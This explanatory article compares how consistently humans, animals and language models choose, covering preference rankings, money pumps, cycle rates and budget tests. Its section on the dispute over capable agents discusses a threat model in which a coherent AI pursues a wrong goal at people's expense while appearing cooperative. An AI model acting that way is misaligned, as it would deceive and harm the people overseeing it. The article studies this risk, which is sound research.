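# Comparing the coherence of humans, animals and language models

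## What coherence means and why it is compared across minds

Coherence is the degree to which the choices of an entity, such as a person, an animal, an ant colony, a company or a language model (a program that learns from a large body of text and then produces text), fit one consistent set of preferences or goals. A customer who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea is less coherent about drinks than one who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and tea over juice. Coherence doesn't limit what an entity may want, so a person who always picks the most painful option can be just as coherent as one who always picks the most pleasant.

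Researchers in several fields score coherence, and some use the scores to argue about whether minds become more or less coherent as they become more capable. Their shared vocabulary comes from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices.

### Preferences, rankings and utility

A preference relation records how an entity compares the options in a set, two at a time. The entity weakly prefers x to y if it considers x at least as good as y. It strictly prefers x to y if it weakly prefers x to y but not y to x, and it is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other.

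Such a relation is a ranking if it meets two conditions, completeness and transitivity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives as axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the entity either prefers one or considers them equally good. Transitivity requires that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z, and the same holds for "at least as good as". *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, calls preferences coherent when they meet both conditions.

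A utility function assigns each option a number, so that preferred options get higher numbers and options the entity is indifferent between get equal numbers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. If both conditions hold, one can rank the options from worst to best, with ties where needed, and use each option's rank as its number.

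Suppose someone choosing among three holidays prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Cardiff to Amsterdam. The numbers 1 for Amsterdam, 2 for Bangkok and 3 for Cardiff represent those preferences, and so do 1, 2 and 900, because at this stage only the order of the numbers matters.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) retells an example from Schumm in which a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because it has the nicer red ball and the green and blue balls seem equally attractive. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, because the other colors seem equally attractive in each comparison. These preferences form a cycle, which no utility function can represent because the number for box 1 would have to be larger than itself.

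Each of the buyer's choices makes sense on its own. She could have such tastes if, in every colour, one ball lay between the other two in attractiveness and was too close to either for her to care about the difference. The same can happen with a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet clearly prefers the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. Her indifference is intransitive because she cannot taste such small differences, and her goals do not conflict. So a failure of transitivity does not by itself reveal a muddled mind, which matters a good deal when the choosers are animals with senses unlike ours.

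Completeness can fail too, and its failures are harder to detect. A person may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. If an experimenter insists, she will give an answer, and it will look like any other preference in the data. Economists who take preference to be merely a disposition to choose see no problem, because they think the forced choice settles what she prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and on that view some forced choices don't reflect a preference. Many of these philosophers also deny that rationality requires completeness. They require only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating transitivity.

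A ranking gives the order of someone's preferences but not their strength. Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed measuring strength with lotteries. We ask the traveller what chance of winning a trip to Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the other prize, would make the lottery as good to her as a certain trip to Bangkok. Suppose she says 3/4. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and she values a lottery at the average of its prizes weighted by their chances, then Bangkok is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. But the 0 and 1 are arbitrary, so we cannot use this method to tell whether Cardiff means more to her than to her neighbour, or how her wish for Cardiff compares with a bee's for nectar. Whether an entity's preferences form a ranking does not depend on these units, which is a large part of why it seems possible to compare coherence across minds.

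### The money pump

The usual objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump, a series of trades in which someone pays to end up with what he had at the start. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example set in 1955. An academic holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to that offer, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship at $5,000 to the associate post. He pays the dean $20 for each of these three swaps in turn, which leaves him with his original contract and $60 poorer. His preferences have not changed, so the dean can repeat the trades.

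The argument works only if the academic will pay something for every swap, whatever he has already spent, and doesn't look ahead. If he knows all three offers in advance, he can see that the last swap would return him to the full professorship with less money, so he stops after the first swap and keeps the assistant post, which he prefers to the original offer.

Gustafsson grants this and builds a money pump that works on people with foresight. The agent holds A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It gets up to three offers in turn, first A less a small fee, then B, then C, and accepting any of them ends the game. At the third offer it would take C over A. Knowing this, it treats the second offer as a choice between B and C, and would take B. So it treats the first offer as a choice between A less the fee and B, and pays the fee. It could have kept A without paying by refusing all three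 offers.

This seems to close the foresight loophole, though it still describes what would happen to an agent that met a particular sequence of offers. Many creatures with cyclic preferences may never meet such a sequence. How much a cycle harms an agent in practice depends on its surroundings, and the two sides of the larger dispute disagree about this, among other things.

### The dispute over capable agents

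People want to compare coherence across very different entities mostly because of an argument about advanced AI, which Grace (2021) reconstructs in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The argument is that an agent, whatever it cares about, does best by giving outcomes consistent values and maximising the expected total. Advanced AI systems will therefore tend to be goal-directed, meaning that they will consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. A system that pursues a goal very competently will usually achieve it, at our expense if its goal differs from ours.

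Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the first step proves much less than it seems to, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that lies twitching on the ground may value that exact sequence of twitches above every other history of the world. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where she began with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted the trip. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the logical point that coherence alone excludes no behaviour, so it cannot require goal-directed behaviour.

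Grace replies that the question is what coherence makes likely, and that an entity that looks coherent from outside may still be in conflict inside. In her example, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for limiting use to the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 bought. One can invent a utility function that favours this sequence, but if the assistant wants the user to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change. Grace sees three ways such waste gets corrected: the agent may reform itself, its designers or a selection process may favour more consistent versions, or consistent rivals may beat it.

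Her argument seems right about the direction of the effect, but she admits that it doesn't give the size. Humans have been under these pressures for hundreds of thousands of years and still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox, a set of choices between lotteries in which many people's answers fit no expected-utility function.

The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein starts from the same fact about humans but reaches the opposite conclusion. In a blog post reporting an informal 2023 survey of experts, he pointed out that the familiar story of a misaligned superintelligence assumes "supercoherence", behaviour far more coherent than that of any person or human institution. Humans seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet he calls them "a hot mess". He proposed that entities become less coherent as they become more intelligent. His reason is that acting for a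 single goal is a severe constraint, which more intelligent systems find harder to satisfy because they are more complex. The language models he had observed were consistent with this proposal. When they misbehaved, they were hardly ever pursuing a rival goal, and small changes in the wording of a request could change what they did.

People are capable and inconsistent, so great capability does not guarantee coherence. But one case cannot show whether capability raises or lowers coherence, so we also need to know how consistent mice, ants, companies and small language models are, on a scale that means the same thing for all of them.

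A capability-coherence curve would show this by plotting each entity as a point, with capability on the horizontal axis and coherence on the vertical axis. Someone who accepts the argument Grace reconstructs would expect the curve to rise, and would take a rise as evidence that future systems will pursue goals, including wrong ones, more and more consistently. Sohl-Dickstein agrees about what a rise would mean and suggests watching for it as a warning sign. If the curve fell, he would conclude that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents. Those are bad, but they are visible at every stage of development, whereas a coherent system with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the error in its goal mattered.

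Neither reading follows automatically, because a rise in coherence wouldn't show which goals the systems pursue, and coherence could fall even as systems become more powerful. Sohl-Dickstein notes that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold while that fraction halves, the entity is still five times as effective as before. The relationship between intelligence and coherence might also change at higher levels of intelligence, for instance if sufficiently intelligent entities notice and remove their own inconsistencies.

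### The measures on offer

Experts in the 2023 survey judged smarter entities to be less coherent, but Mazeika and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in larger language models, which suggests greater coherence. These findings come from different procedures, and there are five main procedures for assessing coherence.

- The cycle rate is the share of sampled triples of options in which an entity's choices form a cycle.
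- Budget-choice indices start from what an entity buys at various prices and incomes, and the best known, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), runs from 0 to 1 according to how far one must shrink the budgets before the inconsistencies disappear, with 1 meaning no shrinking at all.
- Utility-model fit is the accuracy with which a utility model, fitted to some of an entity's choices, predicts the rest.
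- Expert ratings are the judgments of knowledgeable people about how well a single consistent set of goals explains an entity's behaviour.
- Error-incoherence is the share of an entity's total error that comes from variance between attempts and not from a consistent bias.

The procedures come from psychology, economics, machine learning and opinion surveys, and nobody designed them to be compared with one another. Cycle rates and utility models need choices between options, budget indices need prices, and expert ratings need only an observer's opinion. Error-incoherence needs a task with a right answer, or at least a target to measure errors against, and a preference between tea and coffee has neither. A high CCEI or a good utility-model fit counts as more coherence, but a high cycle rate or high error-incoherence counts as less.

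## Deciding what a coherence score is meant to show

A tester has to decide what claim the score should support before choosing among these procedures. Someone who calls a language model coherent may mean that it rarely contradicts itself, that it pursues a goal, or only that it gives the same answer twice. Researchers use "coherent" for at least five properties, and an entity can have one of them and lack another.

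### Five properties with one name

One-time consistency is closest to the definition from decision theory. An entity has it if the choices it makes at one time, before anything can change its preferences, fit a single ranking. Suppose a diner ranks tea over coffee and coffee over juice on Monday, and answers every question about the three accordingly. On Tuesday he reverses the order for no reason. He is consistent on both days, but he lacks stability. An entity is stable if it makes the same choice whenever it is offered the same options, even on another day, in another room or in different words. Another diner chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea every day. She is stable, but her preferences form a cycle. She would get the best possible score on repeat agreement, which is the share of cases in which an entity makes the same choice when the same pair comes up again,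 and the worst on cycle rate.

An entity has goal-fit if an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it pursues one particular goal, even in situations where nobody has watched it before. A beginner at chess has goal-fit, because nearly all his moves make sense as attempts to win. But he blunders every few moves, so he lacks task reliability, which is doing a set task equally well on every attempt. A clerk who never gets a payslip wrong has task reliability, though he may drift from one plan to another in the rest of his life. Someone else set him the task, so we can learn little from his record about what he would pursue if left alone.

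Finally, an entity resists exploitation if nobody can get it to accept trades that leave it with something it likes less than what it could have kept. A man with cyclic tastes who refuses every trade resists exploitation, even though his tastes are inconsistent. A buyer with consistent tastes can still be tricked into buying a fake watch, because knowing which watches he likes best doesn't help him spot a fake.

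The property a coherence score needs to measure depends on the claim it is meant to support. The worry about advanced AI that Grace reconstructs depends on goal-fit in situations that nobody has tested. A firm that wants a model to process its invoices needs task reliability. A low cycle rate is direct evidence of one-time consistency at most, and only if the entity's preferences stayed the same while the tester collected the choices. Inferring goal-fit from a low cycle rate requires a further argument, or evidence that scores for the two properties rise and fall together.

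### Four hard cases

A rock, a thermostat, a person who changes her mind for good reasons and a company with rival departments differ greatly on the five properties.

| Case | One-time consistency | Stability | Goal-fit | Resistance to exploitation | Task reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Trivially | Yes | Trivially | Trivially | Only as a doorstop |
| Thermostat | Yes, over two actions | Yes | In ordinary rooms | Depends on the goal we give it | Yes |
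| Person who changes her mind | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | Depends on the task |
| Company with rival departments | Often not | Often | Partly | Weak | Often |

A reader's comment under *On expected utility, part 1*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats a rock as rational because it prefers to sit there and never acts against that preference. A rock with no preferences also passes a coherence test if, like many philosophers, we require only that its preferences could be extended to a complete, consistent ranking, since any such ranking would do. It fails if we require its preferences to be complete already. When a rock does pass, it is only because it never makes a choice that could go wrong. A test meant to tell us something about minds should therefore require that the entity makes choices and could have chosen otherwise.

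The thermostat acts by turning the heating on below 20 degrees and off above. An observer who assumes that it aims to keep the room at 20 will predict it correctly all winter, but if someone holds an ice pack against the sensor, the thermostat will heat a room that is already warm. Redefining its goal as keeping the sensor at 20 would cover this case too, but only by matching the goal to a mechanism we already knew, and the rule "on below 20, off above" predicts just as much. The thermostat has goal-fit in a narrow range of conditions. Simple entities rarely leave the conditions that suit them, so a tester who samples only those conditions will overrate them.

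A patient might prefer surgery to physiotherapy and physiotherapy to an injection on Monday, then read about the complications of the surgery that night and rank it last on Tuesday. Her ranking is consistent on each day, and her goal is still to get well. Yet if the tester asks her to choose between surgery and physiotherapy and between physiotherapy and the injection on Monday, and between the injection and surgery on Tuesday, her answers form a cycle. She may also lose a deposit by changing her mind, but nobody could have planned that loss without knowing beforehand what she was going to read.

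The company's trouble comes from how it combines wishes. Amartya Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, joked that a committee trying to reflect all its members' wishes in designing a horse might produce something half horse and half something else. Suppose three departments vote on products A, B and C. Sales ranks them A, B, C, engineering B, C, A, and finance C, A, B. One majority then prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so the company's preferences are inconsistent even though each department's are consistent. They are also stable, because the cycle will repeat at every meeting until somebody changes her mind or the voting rule changes. A supplier who could put each switch to a separate vote might sell the company the same three changes over and over, though the company may still ship every order on time.

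### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Two arguments threaten all such tests, whichever property the tester has in mind. One of them is the objection, already mentioned, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a construction that proves it. Call everything that has happened to an entity so far its history h, and call the rule by which it picks an action after each history its policy. Now define a utility function over histories and actions:

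U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over ten steps the entity collects ten points, and anything that departs from its policy even once collects at most nine, so the entity maximises U. The neighbour who cycles through her drinks does too, because U gives her one point for taking juice over tea on a Friday after exactly the week she has had, and no points for taking tea.

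The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern does not rule this out. Shah points out that most of its axioms concern lotteries. In a world without chance, the axioms require only transitive preferences over outcomes, and if the outcomes are whole histories, we can always rank the history that the entity chose above the ones it passed over. Shah used this argument against the inference that an intelligent agent must be goal-directed. He treated the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems as a separate matter.

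The construction is sound, but it has no predictive value, because we can write U down only if we already know what the neighbour does after every history. An ordinary ranking can be used to predict choices we haven't yet observed. A hundred drinks make 4,950 pairs, and a tester could work out a consistent drinker's whole ranking from about 600 well-chosen pairs. The ranking then predicts the other 4,350 or so choices, and any of those predictions could turn out wrong.

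The pressures against waste that Grace describes may also mean that few real entities care about exact sequences of their own actions. But a coherence score is supposed to help test claims like this about which entities come to exist, so the tester can't build this one into the score.

### Any cycle disappears under a finer description

The other argument doesn't rely on a strange utility function. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses the philosopher John Broome's example of a traveller called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to choose home over the mountains. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because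 he sees that choice as cultured.

Maurice's preferences form a cycle, yet he hardly seems irrational. The usual remedy is to split staying at home into two options, according to whether doing so makes him a coward. His preferences then rank four options without a cycle, from best to worst: staying at home without being a coward, Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward.

But this remedy can make anyone's preferences transitive. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates some of the shares when certain others are on offer. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb has a ranking too. The same method removes any cycle, so if we may always split options this way, no preferences violate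 transitivity.

Broome used this problem against followers of David Hume in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). A moderate Humean holds that no preference is irrational on its own but that some sets of preferences are irrational together. Anyone who scores coherence without judging what the entity wants holds much the same position. Broome concluded that this position is untenable, because somebody has to say which differences between outcomes may count. His own principle is that we should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Cowardice might be such a difference, since it could make staying at home worse.

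Filipović doubts that anyone can apply this principle without already knowing which preferences are rational. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly watching it after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly justifies splitting the option, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't.

Working in economics, Sen (1993) similarly argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells Sen's example of a guest who chooses one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered a big apple and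 a small one, she politely takes the small one. Her choices are menu-dependent, meaning that her ranking of two things depends on what else she could have taken or on what she leaves behind. The choices of someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake are also menu-dependent. He takes the smaller of two slices, but when a third, larger slice is added, he takes the one he previously refused.

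### Fixing the options in advance

Both arguments depend on describing the options to fit the choices, so a tester can answer them by fixing the options before collecting any data. Suppose the tester counts each drink as the same option whatever it is paired with. Three drinks make three pairs, and the answers can form eight patterns. Six of these fit a ranking and two are cycles, so an entity can fail the test. If each drink instead counts as a new option whenever it is paired with a different drink, there are six options, each appearing in only one pair, and all eight patterns fit a ranking. Fixing the options as drinks also blocks Shah's construction, because the utility function then applies to drinks and not to histories.

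Every coherence score therefore depends on how the options are described. Maurice's choices among three destinations form a cycle, but that doesn't show he is irrational. Mamou notes that standard decision theory assumes the description captures everything relevant to the chooser, so we can't use the theory to judge whether a description is good. Filipović suggests giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that transitivity is a requirement only in some domains. This seems about right for measurement. We can require transitivity of Herb, who cares only about returns, but not of a dinner guest.

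A tester can check some redescriptions because they make new predictions. If politeness explains the guest's choice, she should take the big apple when she is alone. If she still takes the small one, politeness was the wrong explanation. Herb's redescription only repeats the choices he has already made, so it gives the tester nothing new to check.

### Why animals and models are harder

When the subject is a person, the tester can ask about the reasons for a preference. The philosopher Dreier proposed asking Maurice whether he prefers hiking to staying at home because he cares how the two are related. If he hadn't noticed the cycle in his preferences, or had noticed and didn't care, they are irrational after all. Mamou objects that this question can miss the real reason. In his example, Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but her reason concerns Rome, where she gets homesick when she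 knows she could have stayed at home. To catch every such reason, the tester would have to ask about every pairing, including comparisons that no real choice could present. Asking still helps, and because the tester shares most of Maurice's senses and customs, they can also guess which differences are likely to matter to him.

A bee can't answer questions about its choices, and its senses differ from ours. Two artificial flowers that look identical to the experimenter may differ in ultraviolet light or smell, and hunger may change how much the bee values a drop of sugar water. When the bee's choices form a cycle, the experimenter can nearly always find some difference between trials that would explain the cycle without incoherence, but has few ways to find out whether the bee cared about that difference.

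A language model will explain its choice fluently, but the explanation is more text from the system that made the choice, and the model may produce an equally good explanation for a choice it never made. People also invent reasons afterwards, but with people we have other grounds for judging whether two wordings describe the same option. "Ten people survive" and "ten lives are saved" describe one event, and a person who had to live with that event would have reason to treat them alike. In most tests the model receives only the words, so a model that switches between the two wordings is unstable only if the tester counts them as one option.

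Models are easier to test than people or animals in one respect, because a tester can ask a model every question in a fresh conversation, from the same starting state. A person remembers the previous question, and a bee has already drunk the reward from the previous trial. Starting fresh makes it easier to separate consistency at a single time from changes over time, but the tester still has to decide, before seeing any answers, which wordings count as the same option.

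## Counting cycles in choices between pairs

Once a tester has fixed the options, the simplest way to score one-time consistency is to offer the options in pairs and count the preference cycles. Iida notes that Kendall and Babington Smith based a statistical test on such a count in 1940.

A tester serves a taster every pair from ten soups, 45 pairs in all, and records which soup the taster picks from each. The ten soups also form 120 triples. A triple fits a ranking if one soup beats both of the others, and it is a cycle if each soup beats exactly one other. If 6 of the 120 triples are cycles, the cycle rate is 5%. A hundred soups form 161,700 triples, so the tester may check only a random sample. If the taster has chosen in every pair, any longer cycle implies at least one cycle of three among the same soups, so longer cycles need no separate count.

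### What noise alone produces

A taster with a perfectly consistent ranking will still produce some cycles if she sometimes picks the wrong bowl. Suppose she ranks leek over tomato and tomato over pea, and each choice follows this order with probability p, whatever the pair and whatever she chose before. Her choices can form a cycle in two ways:

- She picks leek over tomato, tomato over pea, and pea over leek. This takes two correct choices and one error, so its probability is p × p × (1 − p).
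- She picks tomato over leek, pea over tomato, and leek over pea. This takes two errors and one correct choice, so its probability is (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p.

The sum is p(1 − p) × [p + (1 − p)], which equals p(1 − p). Her repeat agreement is p² + (1 − p)², because she agrees with herself when she is right twice or wrong twice.

| Chance of following the true order (p) | Repeat agreement | Cycle rate, each pair shown once | Cycle rate, majority of five showings |
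|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin-flipper) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 21% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 1% | about 0.001% |

For choosers of this kind, the scale therefore runs from 0 (perfect consistency) to 25% (chance). A rate of 9% is more than a third of the way to chance.

A low cycle rate may also reflect only low noise. The tasters in the last two rows have equally consistent rankings, but one makes fewer slips. Mazeika and colleagues report cycle rates below 1% for large language models, and a model that followed a ranking slightly more than 99% of the time would produce such rates.

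Some choosers cycle even when their choices contain no random error. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three equally likely sums: £2, £4 or £9 in lottery A, £1, £6 or £8 in B, and £3, £5 or £7 in C. A pays more than B five times in nine, B pays more than C five times in nine, and C pays more than A five times in nine. Someone who always takes the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time, a cycle rate of 100%. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around the same paradox and found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choice.

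With more options, even a chooser like this cannot have a cycle rate near 100%. For an odd number n of options, at most (n³ − n)/24 of the triples can be cycles. That is 5 of the 10 triples for five options, but only 42,925 of the 166,650 triples (25.8%) for 101 options. So over a large set, an entity whose preferences are perfectly stable and as cyclic as possible has almost the same cycle rate as a coin-flipper. Repeat agreement would tell them apart, since the stable entity would score 100% and the coin-flipper about 50%.

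### How the design changes the score

The p in the formula depends on the options as well as the chooser. The taster may pick leek soup over dishwater 99 times in 100, but over a slightly saltier leek soup only 60 times. The difference comes from option spacing, which is how far apart the options lie in value for the chooser, relative to the chooser's noise. *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments* mentions earlier work that linked cycles to the distance between options. If a tester gives a language model a list that runs from a free coffee to a nuclear war, and gives a bee three nearly identical flowers, the model will probably look more consistent, and much of the difference may come from the options.

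A tester with many options may not want to ask about every pair. Mazeika and colleagues chose their comparisons adaptively, using earlier answers to help decide which pairs to ask about next. But a tester can check a triple for a cycle only if she has answers for all three of its pairs. If she asks about a random fifth of the pairs, she can check only about one triple in 125. If she concentrates on pairs whose options seem close in value, the triples she completes will be the ones most prone to cycles.

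She also has to decide how often to show each pair. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes an experiment by Andreas Papandreou in which eighteen students attended six sittings. At each sitting they made 135 choices between bundles of tickets, so many that they would struggle to remember their earlier answers. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) reports an experiment that presented each choice between lotteries 60 times to each person.

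With repeated choices, the tester can count cycles in single responses or in majorities. As the table shows, taking the majority of five responses to each pair cuts the cycle rate of a chooser with p = 0.9 from 9% to under 1%, though the chooser has not changed. Majorities better show whether the entity has a consistent ranking under the noise, while single responses better predict how it will choose next time. But a majority of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) therefore uses two standards for models that compare violations of seven moral principles. The looser standard requires a model to follow a single order at least half the time in every pair, and the stricter one at least 90% of the time.

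The rate of cycles depends on how the tester handles ties. If the tester forbids them, a taster who likes all soups equally has to guess, and on average 25% of her triples will be cycles. If the tester allows them, each pair has three possible answers and each triple has 27 possible patterns. Only 13 of these fit a ranking with ties. Two are cycles, and the other 12 are failures that involve a tie, such as finding A as good as B and B as good as C but preferring A to C. Someone who picks among the three answers at random therefore scores 7% if the tester counts only cycles, and 52% if the tester counts every failure. Many of the failures that involve a tie are as innocent as that of the coffee drinker who could not taste one grain of sugar. Iida points out that Kendall and Babington Smith's test assumes no ties and is harder to apply when there are some.

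The score also depends on how many items are checked for cycles at a time. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) scores language models by the share of randomly sampled subsets of K items that contain no cycle, and it warns that this share tends to fall as K grows. Choosing between each pair by coin flip would produce no cycle in 75% of subsets of three, 37.5% of subsets of four and about 12% of subsets of five.

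Slater (1961) argued in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons* for counting inconsistent responses instead of triples, and objected that Kendall and Babington Smith had given only simplicity and convenience as reasons for using triples. His objection has some merit. If the taster ranks ten soups perfectly but picks the worst over the best, she creates eight cycles, one for each soup in between. If she instead picks the lower of two neighbours in her ranking, she creates none, because her choices then fit a ranking with those two swapped.

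### A chooser that always takes the first option

Suppose an entity always picks whichever option comes first, regardless of what the options are. This is an extreme form of position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of its position or label. Testers have found milder forms in language models.

If the tester always lists the soups in the same order, such as alphabetically, an entity that always picks the first soup named will choose leek over pea, pea over tomato and leek over tomato. It produces no cycles, and its repeat agreement is perfect. If she randomises the order within each pair, its cycle rate is 25%, the same as if it chose by flipping a coin. If she happens to ask "leek or pea?", "pea or tomato?" and "tomato or leek?", its cycle rate is 100%.

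Showing every pair in both orders exposes the position bias, because the entity then picks each soup in a pair exactly half the time. But a tester who records these even splits as indifference will still give it a perfect score, because indifference between all soups is a consistent ranking. She therefore has to check separately how often the choice follows the position. This matters especially for language models, because *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) found that small changes in how a choice appears could produce very different output.

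### May's marriage partners

The mathematician Kenneth May ran a well-known early experiment on human cycles, which he used in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) to argue that utility theory often cannot represent people's preferences. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, give their descriptions:

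| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

According to Moscati, May showed the students one pair at a time, on different occasions, and did not allow ties. Seventeen students (27%) chose in a cycle, all of them taking A over B, B over C and C over A. The other 45 gave consistent rankings, and 21 of them ranked the options from most to least intelligent.

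May thought the 17 had picked whichever candidate was better on two of the three criteria. A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. The company with three departments had the same problem, but here one person's three criteria take the place of the departments' votes.

Coin flips could produce a cycle rate of 27%, but they would be very unlikely to make all 17 cycles run the same way. Each direction would be equally likely, so the chance of that is 1 in 65,536. Equal noise around one shared ranking doesn't fit well either, because a cycle rate near 25% requires p to be near 0.5, and then the two directions are again about equally common.

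Moscati reports that some later authors blamed the cycles on the lack of a tie option. They seem to have been partly right. The 38 students who took A over B and B over C split 21 to 17 between A and C, which is roughly what we would expect if many of them had no preference between those two and guessed. With a tie option, there might have been far fewer cycles. But any of these students who called A and C a tie would still have violated transitivity.

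Neither account mentions a second round, so we can't tell how many of the 17 would have repeated their cycle. The sociologist Arnold Rose did run a second round in a study published in 1957, which Moscati also describes. Rose showed 74 students every pair from a list of 13 crimes, asked which crime in each pair was more serious, and repeated the questions two months later. He found 341 cycles the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90% of the first 341 did not recur. Those that did recur involved crimes that the students had ranked close together at the start, and Rose attributed nearly all of the cycles to carelessness or chance.

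Only three of Rose's students had no cycles, so 96% were inconsistent at least once. Yet if all 341 cycles were cycles of three, they made up only 1.6% of the triples. May's 27% is a share of both students and triples, because each student faced only one triple. The comparable figure from Rose's study is the 1.6%.

*Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018) cites a finding by Humphrey that cycles persisted when people faced the same triple a second time. In *Transitive mate preferences*, Wang, He and He returned to May's subject and had people choose repeatedly between potential partners. All four transitive models they tested explained the choices better than any of the four that allowed cycles. May's result is good evidence that people can cycle in a consistent direction, but because he built his candidates so that the criteria conflicted, it doesn't show how often people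 cycle when choosing among partners they might actually meet.

### What to report beside a cycle rate

To use someone else's cycle rate, a reader needs the list of options, the reason for choosing them, and the method for selecting pairs and triples. The tester should also state how often she showed each pair, the order of the options, whether she counted single responses or majorities, and how she treated ties. It helps to include a random chooser's score under the same rules, which can be 7%, 25% or 52% depending only on how ties are treated. If most cycles run in one direction, as May's did, she should report that too.

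The number of triples can make a result look more precise than it is. Twenty options make 1,140 triples but only 190 pairs, and each choice between a pair affects 18 triples. Researchers should therefore estimate the margin of error by repeating the choices or testing more entities, not by treating the triples as 1,140 independent observations.

Repeat agreement is probably the most useful number to report alongside the cycle rate. If a chooser has the same probability p of error on every pair, it changes its answer on 2p(1 − p) of repeats, which is exactly twice its cycle rate. Suppose two entities both have a cycle rate of 9%. If one changes its answer on 18% of repeats, noise alone could account for all its cycles. If the other changes its answer on only 1% of repeats, equal noise would give it a cycle rate of about 0.5%, so most of its cycles will probably recur when the tester asks again.

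## Measuring violations in budget choices

Economists test consistency by having an entity spend a series of budgets on the same few goods while the prices change. They learn more from each budget choice than from a choice between two goods, because a shopper who spends £10 on one basket passes over every other basket that £10 would have bought. They have run these tests mostly on people, sometimes on rats, pigeons and monkeys, and since 2023 on language models.

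### A shopper who fails

Suppose a shopper has £10 to spend on apples and pears. At the market, apples cost £2 a kilo and pears £1, and she picks 4 kilos of apples and 2 of pears. At the corner shop, apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she picks 2 kilos of apples and 4 of pears. She makes both choices at one sitting, so her tastes have little time to change in between. The tester then draws one choice at random and gives her that basket, so she has a reason to take both choices seriously.

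Each basket costs £10 where she picked it and would have cost £8 in the other shop. So at the market she could have bought the corner-shop basket and had £2 left for more fruit. If she always likes more fruit, she must prefer the market basket. But by the same reasoning, her choice at the corner shop means she must prefer the corner-shop basket.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules this out. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using such axioms to score and train language models, and states GARP in terms of costs. Here p_t denotes the prices at choice t, x_t the basket the entity buys, and p_t·x_s the cost of basket x_s at those prices.

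- The entity directly reveals a preference for x_t over x_s if p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t, meaning that it could have afforded x_s when it bought x_t.
- It reveals the preference indirectly if a chain of direct ones leads from x_t to x_s.
- GARP requires that whenever it reveals a preference for x_t over x_s in either way, p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s. In other words, x_t was not strictly cheaper than x_s when the entity bought x_s.

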